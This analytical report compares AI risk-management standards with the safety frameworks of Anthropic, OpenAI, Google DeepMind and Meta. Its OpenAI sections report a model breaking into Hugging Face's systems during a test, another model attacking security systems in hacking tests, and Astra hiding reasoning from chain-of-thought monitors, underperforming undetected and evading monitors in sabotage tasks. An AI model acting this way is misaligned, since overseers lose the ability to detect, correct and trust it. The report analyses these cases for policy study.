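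It uses the safety definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51. Harm means damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can lead to one of those. Interference with a right counts even if it causes no loss. For example, it is harm if somebody reads your personal information without consent, even if you never find out.

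In the hospital example, a developer following prEN 18228 would not count its own financial losses as risks. It would have to decide whether a 1% chance of injuring 500 patients is acceptable. The draft defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", so the developer could not justify its decision by its own objectives alone, as it could under ISO/IEC 23894.

The draft, however, leaves the acceptable level to providers. It requires them to establish objective criteria, and an annex covers the supporting evidence. An auditor could therefore ask the developer why it considers 1% acceptable and what evidence it has. This is a clear improvement on guidance that a company can follow just by considering the issue, though two providers could still choose very different limits.

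The process starts from a system's intended purpose and then considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse. This suits the hiring filter. Its vendor would have to carry out the process, because the draft is addressed to organisations that provide AI systems. The developer of a general-purpose model would again struggle to state an intended purpose. The draft's definition of a provider mentions general-purpose models, but its scope covers AI systems.

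The draft reached the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after its due date. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany took public comments on it from 11 September to 11 November. Publication is forecast for 30 March 2027.

### Is consensus too slow for AI?

The delays support the common complaint that standards committees cannot keep up with AI. The 2024 outline of TS 25568 mentions AI agents only in passing, as something that generated content can "empower". The Berkeley profile on agents came out three months before TS 25568 reached its committee draft. Unless the committee has since added much more about agents, its document will be out of date on that subject when it is published.

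Drafting is only part of the delay. The vote on the TS 25568 proposal lasted 12 weeks, and a full International Standard would then spend at least another 26 weeks in comment periods and votes, for a total of at least 38 weeks excluding drafting. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) reports that the two organisations want committee members to use AI to work more efficiently. This may shorten the drafting, but national bodies will still need time to read the text and consult people in their own countries.

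The delay affected the law in Europe. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to the availability of standards and other support, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to an updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

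CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. In September 2025 their technical board postponed new AI projects outside the Commission's request, though it accepted that some met a real market need (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11*, 2025). They also decided to skip the final vote on delayed standards that did well in the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

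Skipping the vote seems to have worked for at least one standard, EN 18286 on quality management. In October 2025 its enquiry was still some weeks away. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. Citation makes it a harmonised standard, with legal benefits for companies that follow it. The drawback of skipping the vote is that comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version, so companies may spend a year or two following a text with known faults.

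The first argument for the slower process is legitimacy. A frontier developer can write its own safety policy and change it next month, whereas many countries must approve an ISO standard before it is published, including some with no frontier developer of their own. This argument is weaker if outsiders cannot see how the text was developed. In a letter to the Commission, the European Ombudsman explained that Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, had complained in 2025 about how the Commission ensures that AI standards work is transparent and inclusive. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman found no maladministration in November 2026 but still asked the Commission for more transparency.

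Shared documents also let outsiders compare companies, and the terms in them have often been in use for years. Makers of other products used Guide 51's definition of risk long before anyone applied it to AI. A committee can get newer terms wrong, as TS 25568 does with "specification gaming", but other experts have a chance to correct the error during the comment stages.

Writing standards quickly can also do harm where the science is unsettled, because a standard could lock in a poor method for years. If a standard had adopted Anthropic's 2023 figure of 100 hours of expert testing per subject, auditors might still be checking for 100 hours, whether or not that is enough for a newer model.

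The complaint about speed is only partly right. Definitions, the contents of an incident report and the division of work between companies change slowly enough for a committee to settle them. Test methods and danger levels probably belong in documents that can be revised within months. A standard can still require developers to set their danger levels in advance and justify them, much as prEN 18228 does with its criteria for acceptable risk.

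## How frontier developers' safety frameworks work

Several AI developers set danger levels for their models in advance, in policies they write themselves. These frontier safety frameworks cover a few very severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Developers deal with more ordinary problems, such as biased or invented answers, in other policies.

### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul summit

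Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy assigned each level of model ability a set of required protections, called an AI Safety Level. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

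On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and a few more companies joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to:

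- assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the life cycle, including before release
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds
- tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, apart from sensitive details, and explain how outsiders take part.

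The fourth promise is the strongest, but the companies choose their own thresholds. A company could keep this promise by setting a threshold that its models were unlikely to reach. The commitments are also voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them.

### The common mechanism

The frameworks use different terms, but most follow roughly the same steps. The developer in the hospital example might apply them like this:

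1. **Name a risk domain.** It chooses cyberattacks.
2. **Set a capability threshold.** It decides that a model is dangerous if it can break into a well-defended hospital network without expert help.
3. **Test the model at set times.** It runs model evaluations during development and again before release.
4. **Apply the matching safeguards.** If the model reaches the threshold, the developer trains it to refuse such requests, monitors its use, and protects the weights from theft.
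5. **Decide what to do with the model.** It decides whether to continue training, let its own staff use the model, or release it.
6. **Publish a report.** It describes the tests, the safeguards and the decision.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, so the developer can act without first estimating the probability of an attack. This is useful for harms that have never happened. The developer still has to judge how much risk remains once safeguards are in place, and the threshold doesn't help with that.

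The fifth step includes training and internal use because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company's web page still listed it as current when updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). For each of its four thresholds, the policy describes Anthropic's own plan and, separately, what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

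| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters, access controls and red-teaming | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
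| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and share warning signs with policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups too |
| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting, catastrophic effects | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
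| AI automates research or dramatically accelerates it | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of the model's behaviour, and reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious employees and the models themselves |

The table has no row for cyberattacks, so a model could become very good at hacking hospitals without crossing any of these thresholds, although Anthropic has other policies on misuse.

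The "strong argument" replaced fixed lists of controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an example. Its section on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

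Anthropic separated the second and third columns when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now expects to carry out its own plan whatever other companies do, but does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

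Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ most from its own plan on automated research. It recommends that developers restrict even their chief executives' ability to misuse a model. Its own plan includes comprehensive logs, which could reveal such misuse but might not prevent it.

#### When has AI research doubled in speed?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two tests, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic considers the second met if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress, compared with the fastest extended period without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

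Under Anthropic's definition, progress has doubled when one year brings the gain that would normally take two. If computing power normally grows threefold in a year and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Doubled progress would therefore mean an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

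In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that its threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI, and AI research tools restored it to its old level, the tools would have doubled the speed of research without meeting the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, which it acknowledges has been hard to define. An outsider would find it harder still to check, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

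#### How the testing rules changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had more exact rules for testing. The first called for new tests at least every three months, with a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute so that Anthropic would have warning before a model reached a dangerous level. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

Reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had completed its latest tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The October 2024 version of the policy allowed six months between tests and replaced the buffer with informal estimates.

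The buffer matters much more than the three-day delay because it was the part of the policy meant to give Anthropic time to prepare. Anthropic said the science could not yet support a precise figure. That was probably true, but it was also true when the company promised one.

#### Risk Reports and delays

Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

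Anthropic's board and trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research:

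- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

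Suppose the first situation applies and Anthropic needs six months to complete its safety argument, but a competitor catches up after four. Anthropic's duty to delay then ends, unless the competitor's safety measures bring the second situation into effect. If several companies are level and one has weak safeguards, neither commitment requires Anthropic to wait.

### OpenAI's two levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two main capability levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the Critical level could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

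OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, still had separate headings for High and Critical tests in the old categories, so the levels remained in use during the rewrite.

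### One threshold, from wording to release

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is one of the few top-level thresholds that a company has declared a model to have reached. A model meets it if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
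- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when a user gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

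The 2025 framework goes further on paper, calling for a halt to development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. But OpenAI writes the specifications, so it can end the halt as soon as it decides what the controls should be. In practice, it paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August.

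#### The evidence

Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

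Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both. For the browser, it built an attack that began when the browser opened a file. The attack then escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI placed Astra at the higher level, which was the cautious reading of the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few, so a company that wanted to avoid the higher level could have argued that Astra fell short.

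#### The safeguards and the decision

OpenAI considered the risk that criminals could misuse Astra to cause severe harm and the risk that Astra could cause such harm by taking unauthorised actions itself. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, added filters, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In tests where users try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, so OpenAI still depends on its filters and on noticing suspicious accounts.

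OpenAI based its test for unauthorised actions on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem it knew about, but weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody thought to test.

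Monitoring was meant to catch what the training missed, but OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system for training and internal use aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports evidence against that decision. Astra's monitors read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately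 do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI responded that these results came largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely overall to break security rules than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is reasonable evidence that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the framework requires the risk to be sufficiently low, not just lower than its predecessor's, and Astra is also much better at hacking. OpenAI's summaries include no figure for the remaining risk and no limit to compare it with, so readers can follow the steps of the decision but can't check the final judgement that the risk is low enough.

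### Other designs: Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The framework also described an approach to models that might resist human control. Google DeepMind uses early warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. The Berkeley profile's margin of safety has the same purpose.

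The 2025 revision added manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on important matters at a large scale. It also extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models with advanced research abilities. Those reviews had mainly concerned public release, although a model that speeds up AI research could have its greatest effect inside the company.

Meta's framework of February 2025 started from a list of catastrophic outcomes that Meta wanted to prevent, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network, and described scenarios that could lead to them. Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a model made a scenario significantly easier without fully enabling it, Meta would limit access to the model and not release it until the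 risk had been reduced.

The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework can change the decision. Suppose Meta's new model can break into a hospital network, but anyone can already download a competitor's model that does the same. Under an ability threshold like OpenAI's, the new model counts as dangerous regardless of what else is available. Under Meta's, it may not count as critical because it does not uniquely enable the attack. This avoids holding back a model that adds little risk. However, two companies could each release a dangerous model and claim that it adds no risk because the other's is already available.

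### Which promises are firm?

The frameworks mix firm commitments with plans and intentions. Companies usually write "will" for firm commitments and "may", "expects to" or "would strongly consider" for the rest.

| Subject | Firm | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reports | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months and disclose that it has made redactions | What to redact |
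| Anthropic's safeguards | Keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as today's | Whether to follow the industry recommendations, and whether to change its published safety goals |
| Anthropic's delays | Delay in the two situations that depend on competitors | Whether to pause in any other situation |
| OpenAI's safeguards | Sufficiently minimise severe risks before releasing a High or Critical model | What counts as sufficient, and whether to relax the requirements if a competitor acts less carefully |

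Most of Anthropic's firm promises are about procedure. It will share full, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, protect staff who report violations, and pay for an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its main procedures. It must also get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. These promises can be checked, but they don't commit Anthropic to any particular level of safety.

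A developer can change even a firm promise in the next version of its framework. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the February rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. On this view, people had read the 2023 promise to pause as more binding than it was.

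#### Why developers keep discretion

Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

OpenAI has a similar exception. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

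The argument is partly right, because a pause by one company would not stop the others. But every company can make the same argument about its competitors, and if they all do, none of them is committed to stopping. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the companies' promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed their thresholds, which made no exception for competitors' behaviour.

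The developers' other reason is that test methods and safeguards go out of date. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future models. This is a good reason to let staff replace a test with a better one, but not to leave open how much risk is acceptable, because the acceptable level does not depend on the test.

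#### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Discretion proved important when Anthropic reached its own threshold for automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

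Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic stated that this model had probably not met the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

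Reaching the threshold did not automatically require Anthropic to stop, because its commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing. It nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral and said he hoped to formalise them over time.

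Amodei still opposed stopping AI development, but argued for slowing it. A pause in general release gives Anthropic more time to prepare safeguards against misuse by customers. It does less to address the risk from automated research, because Anthropic's own staff can use a model for that before anyone else has access. Amodei also proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, which would address that risk more directly.

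## Choosing which risks to assess and how much risk to accept

Frontier safety frameworks and ISO's standards both describe how to manage risk, but AI developers wrote their frameworks mostly without using the standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the two. It covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, chosen because they were among the most established. The standards it covers are ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971, which is about risk management for medical devices. For each stage of risk management, the paper describes what the standards specify, what the frameworks do, and what a future standard for frontier AI should borrow from either.

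The comparison gives no scores. It relies on published documents, and companies may do more internally than those documents show. It is also slightly out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have changed their frameworks since October 2025 and OpenAI is rewriting its own.

### Scope without an intended use

Safety standards start from a product's intended use, which the developer of a general-purpose model can't state. Ziosi and colleagues found that it is unclear how frameworks should handle scope. Their comparison and 2026 list of open problems suggest some substitutes for intended use.

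One possible scope is foreseeable misuse, which the Berkeley profile also emphasises. In the hospital example, the scope might be "criminals with little training who use the model to attack a hospital network". That is nearly as specific as the purpose of the hiring filter, and a team can design tests for it. But a scope limited to misuse leaves out harm that nobody intends, such as bad medical advice.

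The developer can also treat its own use of the model as a defined context. It knows which employees use the model, on which computers and with what permissions, so it can set a scope much as the bank did for its loan software. Ziosi and colleagues add that internal use can create severe risks, which makes it worth assessing for its own sake. But an assessment of internal use, such as coding agents in a research department, reveals little about the risks of a very different use, such as a tutoring app for children.

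Customer contracts and monitoring after release can show the developer how its model is used outside the company. If it finds that 3% of conversations are about drug doses, a use nobody planned for, it can add medical advice to the scope of its risk assessment, but many people will already have received such advice by then.

Someone still has to decide where the assessed system ends. Suppose the firm behind the tutoring app trains the model further and connects it to another company's search tool. Ziosi and colleagues report in their 2026 list that no standard way exists to list such dependencies or assign responsibility for the points where the parts meet. An accident at one of those points could fall outside all three companies' assessments.

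### A search for risks or a fixed list

ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that an organisation identify its own risks by examining its assets, risk sources, events, controls and consequences. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks instead tend to name a few catastrophic risks in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and then describe how to assess those.

In 2025, OpenAI and Meta published the criteria they used to decide which risks to include on their lists of risks. OpenAI used five criteria, and Meta used four of those five.

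| Test | What it means | Who used it | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how AI would lead to the harm | Both | Harms that nobody has thought of |
| Measurable | Tests can track the ability behind the harm | OpenAI | Abilities that outsiders can't study, such as building nuclear weapons |
| Severe or catastrophic | For OpenAI, death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Both | An attack that injures 500 patients |
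| Net new | Existing tools without frontier AI could not produce the outcome at that scale or cost, or for that kind of attacker | Both | Old crimes that AI makes no easier |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Both | Harms that build up slowly and that someone could still stop |

The hospital attack is too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, although OpenAI would still check for the hacking ability because cybersecurity is on its list. Slow harms are a bigger problem. Suppose a model gives subtly wrong advice about drug doses, and 3,000 people die over five years, as many as in a serious terrorist attack. This harm fails the last test because the developer could correct the model after the first reports. It may also fail the "net new" test, since people got bad medical advice long before AI.

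Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 successor to its earlier framework, keeps the four tests. Meta acknowledges in it that some catastrophic harms may fail these tests because they unfold gradually or are partly remediable, and leaves those harms to its other safety processes. This division is reasonable if those processes are equally strict, but the framework's promises about testing and withholding a model don't cover these harms.

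The tests also leave much room for judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and, in its view, often needed societal solutions. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, though the two companies were looking at much the same technology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of twelve developers monitored only two to four areas of risk, and that most developers did not explain their choice.

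#### Why a developer may still want a list

A fixed list of risks lets a developer study a few dangers in depth. It can hire biologists, build tests over several years and compare each model with the last, which would be hard if it had to identify risks from scratch for every assessment. Outsiders can check whether it ran the tests. The Frontier Model Forum adds that governments generally recognise the risks on these lists, whereas views of other AI risks can vary between cultures.

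The standard's open search does not guarantee that a company will find the right risks either. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends learning from incident reports, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or the worst ones. Incident databases also omit events that have never happened. A company could quickly complete all five of the standard's lists and still learn less than a competitor that spent six months studying a single risk, such as biological weapons.

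So the best approach is probably to combine a list of known risks with a serious search for others. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which borrows from nuclear power and aviation, proposes that a developer start with the known risks in the research literature and leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer should record the reason for any exclusion. It should also pay for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a list of categories.

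They give an example of what such testers might find. A developer may have assumed that a model can help with biological weapons only through what it learned in training. But if the model can read very long documents, a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The developer already had biology on its list but had not assessed this route to harm.

Some developers have moved in this direction. Meta's 2026 framework provides for workshops with experts to find new catastrophic outcomes, and it covers loss of control, which the 2025 version did not. However, anything the experts find must still pass the same four tests. Google DeepMind (2025) added "systematic risk identification" to its framework that September. But lists of risks may also be written into law. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for US rules would have developers test their models against four named categories of risk,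 and a legislature would probably update such a list less often than a company updates its framework.

### What a numerical limit looks like

Risk criteria under ISO/IEC 23894 are based on consequences and likelihood, while the companies' frameworks use capability thresholds, with a model's abilities as a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies rarely explained how a given ability corresponded to a given likelihood and severity of harm.

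Risk can change while a model's capabilities stay the same, and a capability threshold does not account for such changes. For example, the risk falls if hospitals repair the flaws that a model can exploit, and it rises if a criminal group starts recruiting people to use the model.

The same level may also mean different things for different subjects. OpenAI uses "Critical" for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the label doesn't show whether the two carry a similar amount of risk. Companies also seldom explained why they set their thresholds where they did. Ziosi and colleagues named Anthropic as one of the most explicit because it said it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. That explains the idea of having levels, but not how dangerous a model has to be to reach one.

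The US Federal Aviation Administration has a criterion of the kind the standards describe. It limits catastrophic failures, which it defines as those that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing", to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, while a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take about 33 years. Because the rule specifies a consequence, a likelihood and a unit of exposure, a manufacturer and a regulator can agree on what it means even if they disagree about whether a design meets it.

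A government agency sets that limit, and the manufacturer has to show that it meets the limit. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found the same division of roles in the nuclear, food and pharmaceutical industries. US nuclear operators, for example, must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year of operation. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers. It applies the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") and judges each plant individually. Anthropic's "strong argument" for safety resembles the British approach, except that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough.

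#### Does frontier AI have the data?

Engineers calculate a new aircraft's risk of crashing from the failure rates of its parts, since no manufacturer flies one for a billion hours before selling it. In a simplified case, an aircraft crashes only if three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any given hour. The chance of a crash in any given hour is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion.

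The calculation needs a failure rate for each part and good reason to believe that the parts fail independently, and a frontier developer usually has neither. Suppose it protects a model with three safeguards that each miss one harmful request in 1,000. If the misses were independent, only one harmful request in a billion would get past all three. But safeguards, unlike aircraft parts, face attackers who try to make them fail together. An attacker who finds a wording that defeats the first safeguard may find that it defeats the others too, and can then reuse or sell it.

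A developer would need about 300 years without an event to be 95% confident, from that record alone, that the event has less than a 1% chance of happening each year. The developer's models are out of date within months, so waiting for this evidence would take far too long.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to roughly estimate the risk of even rare catastrophes. The method breaks a scenario into steps and first estimates the risk without AI, using the historical frequency of similar events, case studies and expert judgement, then estimates how much a language model adds. This can work for cyberattacks, which have a long history, but it is harder for loss of control, where there is no earlier period without AI to compare with.

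Nobody can currently tell whether a frontier AI model meets a risk limit of one in a billion, so a coarser limit is more realistic. Campos and colleagues suggest describing the harm in words and putting a number only on its probability, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes broad categories of expected harm, each with responses that the developer chooses in advance. Because the categories are broad, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three may still fall in the right one.

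### Connecting ability, safeguards and risk

Campos and colleagues also propose a way to keep capability thresholds but tie them to an amount of risk. The developer sets three things:

- a **risk tolerance**, the level of risk it commits not to exceed
- a **key risk indicator**, something measurable that stands in for the danger, such as a score on a hacking test
- a **key control indicator**, something measurable that stands in for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they stop.

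Any two of these determine the third. Invented numbers for the hospital example illustrate this. The developer will tolerate a 1% chance per year that its model enables a successful attack, and it expects 200 people a year to ask the model for help with an attack. Experts estimate each attacker's chance of success from the model's score on the hacking test.

| | Current model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
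| Score on the hacking test | 60% | 75% |
| Chance that an attacker with the model's help succeeds | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Attackers the safeguards may let through each year | 10 | 2 |
| Share of the 200 that the safeguards must stop | 95% | 99% |

If the safeguards still stop only 95% when the next model is ready, ten attackers will get help and the yearly risk will be about 4%. Campos and colleagues would then have the developer pause development until the safeguards are good enough. A developer that went ahead anyway would have to admit that it had raised its tolerance from 1% to 4%. Under most current frameworks, it could call the safeguards "sufficient" at either level, and outsiders couldn't tell which level it had accepted.

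The weak point is the second row of the table. If the experts are wrong and attackers succeed ten times as often as they estimated, the risk from the current model is close to 10%, but the developer will believe it is 1%. To keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%, the proposal's example, also fictional, requires a set level of security once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* concedes in a footnote that establishing such links "remains challenging" with current methods.

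This is a good reason to distrust the 1% figure, but not to go back to thresholds set without numerical estimates. Those thresholds depend on the same guesses about attackers, but the developer doesn't write the guesses down. With the table, a critic can say which estimate looks wrong and work out how much it matters.

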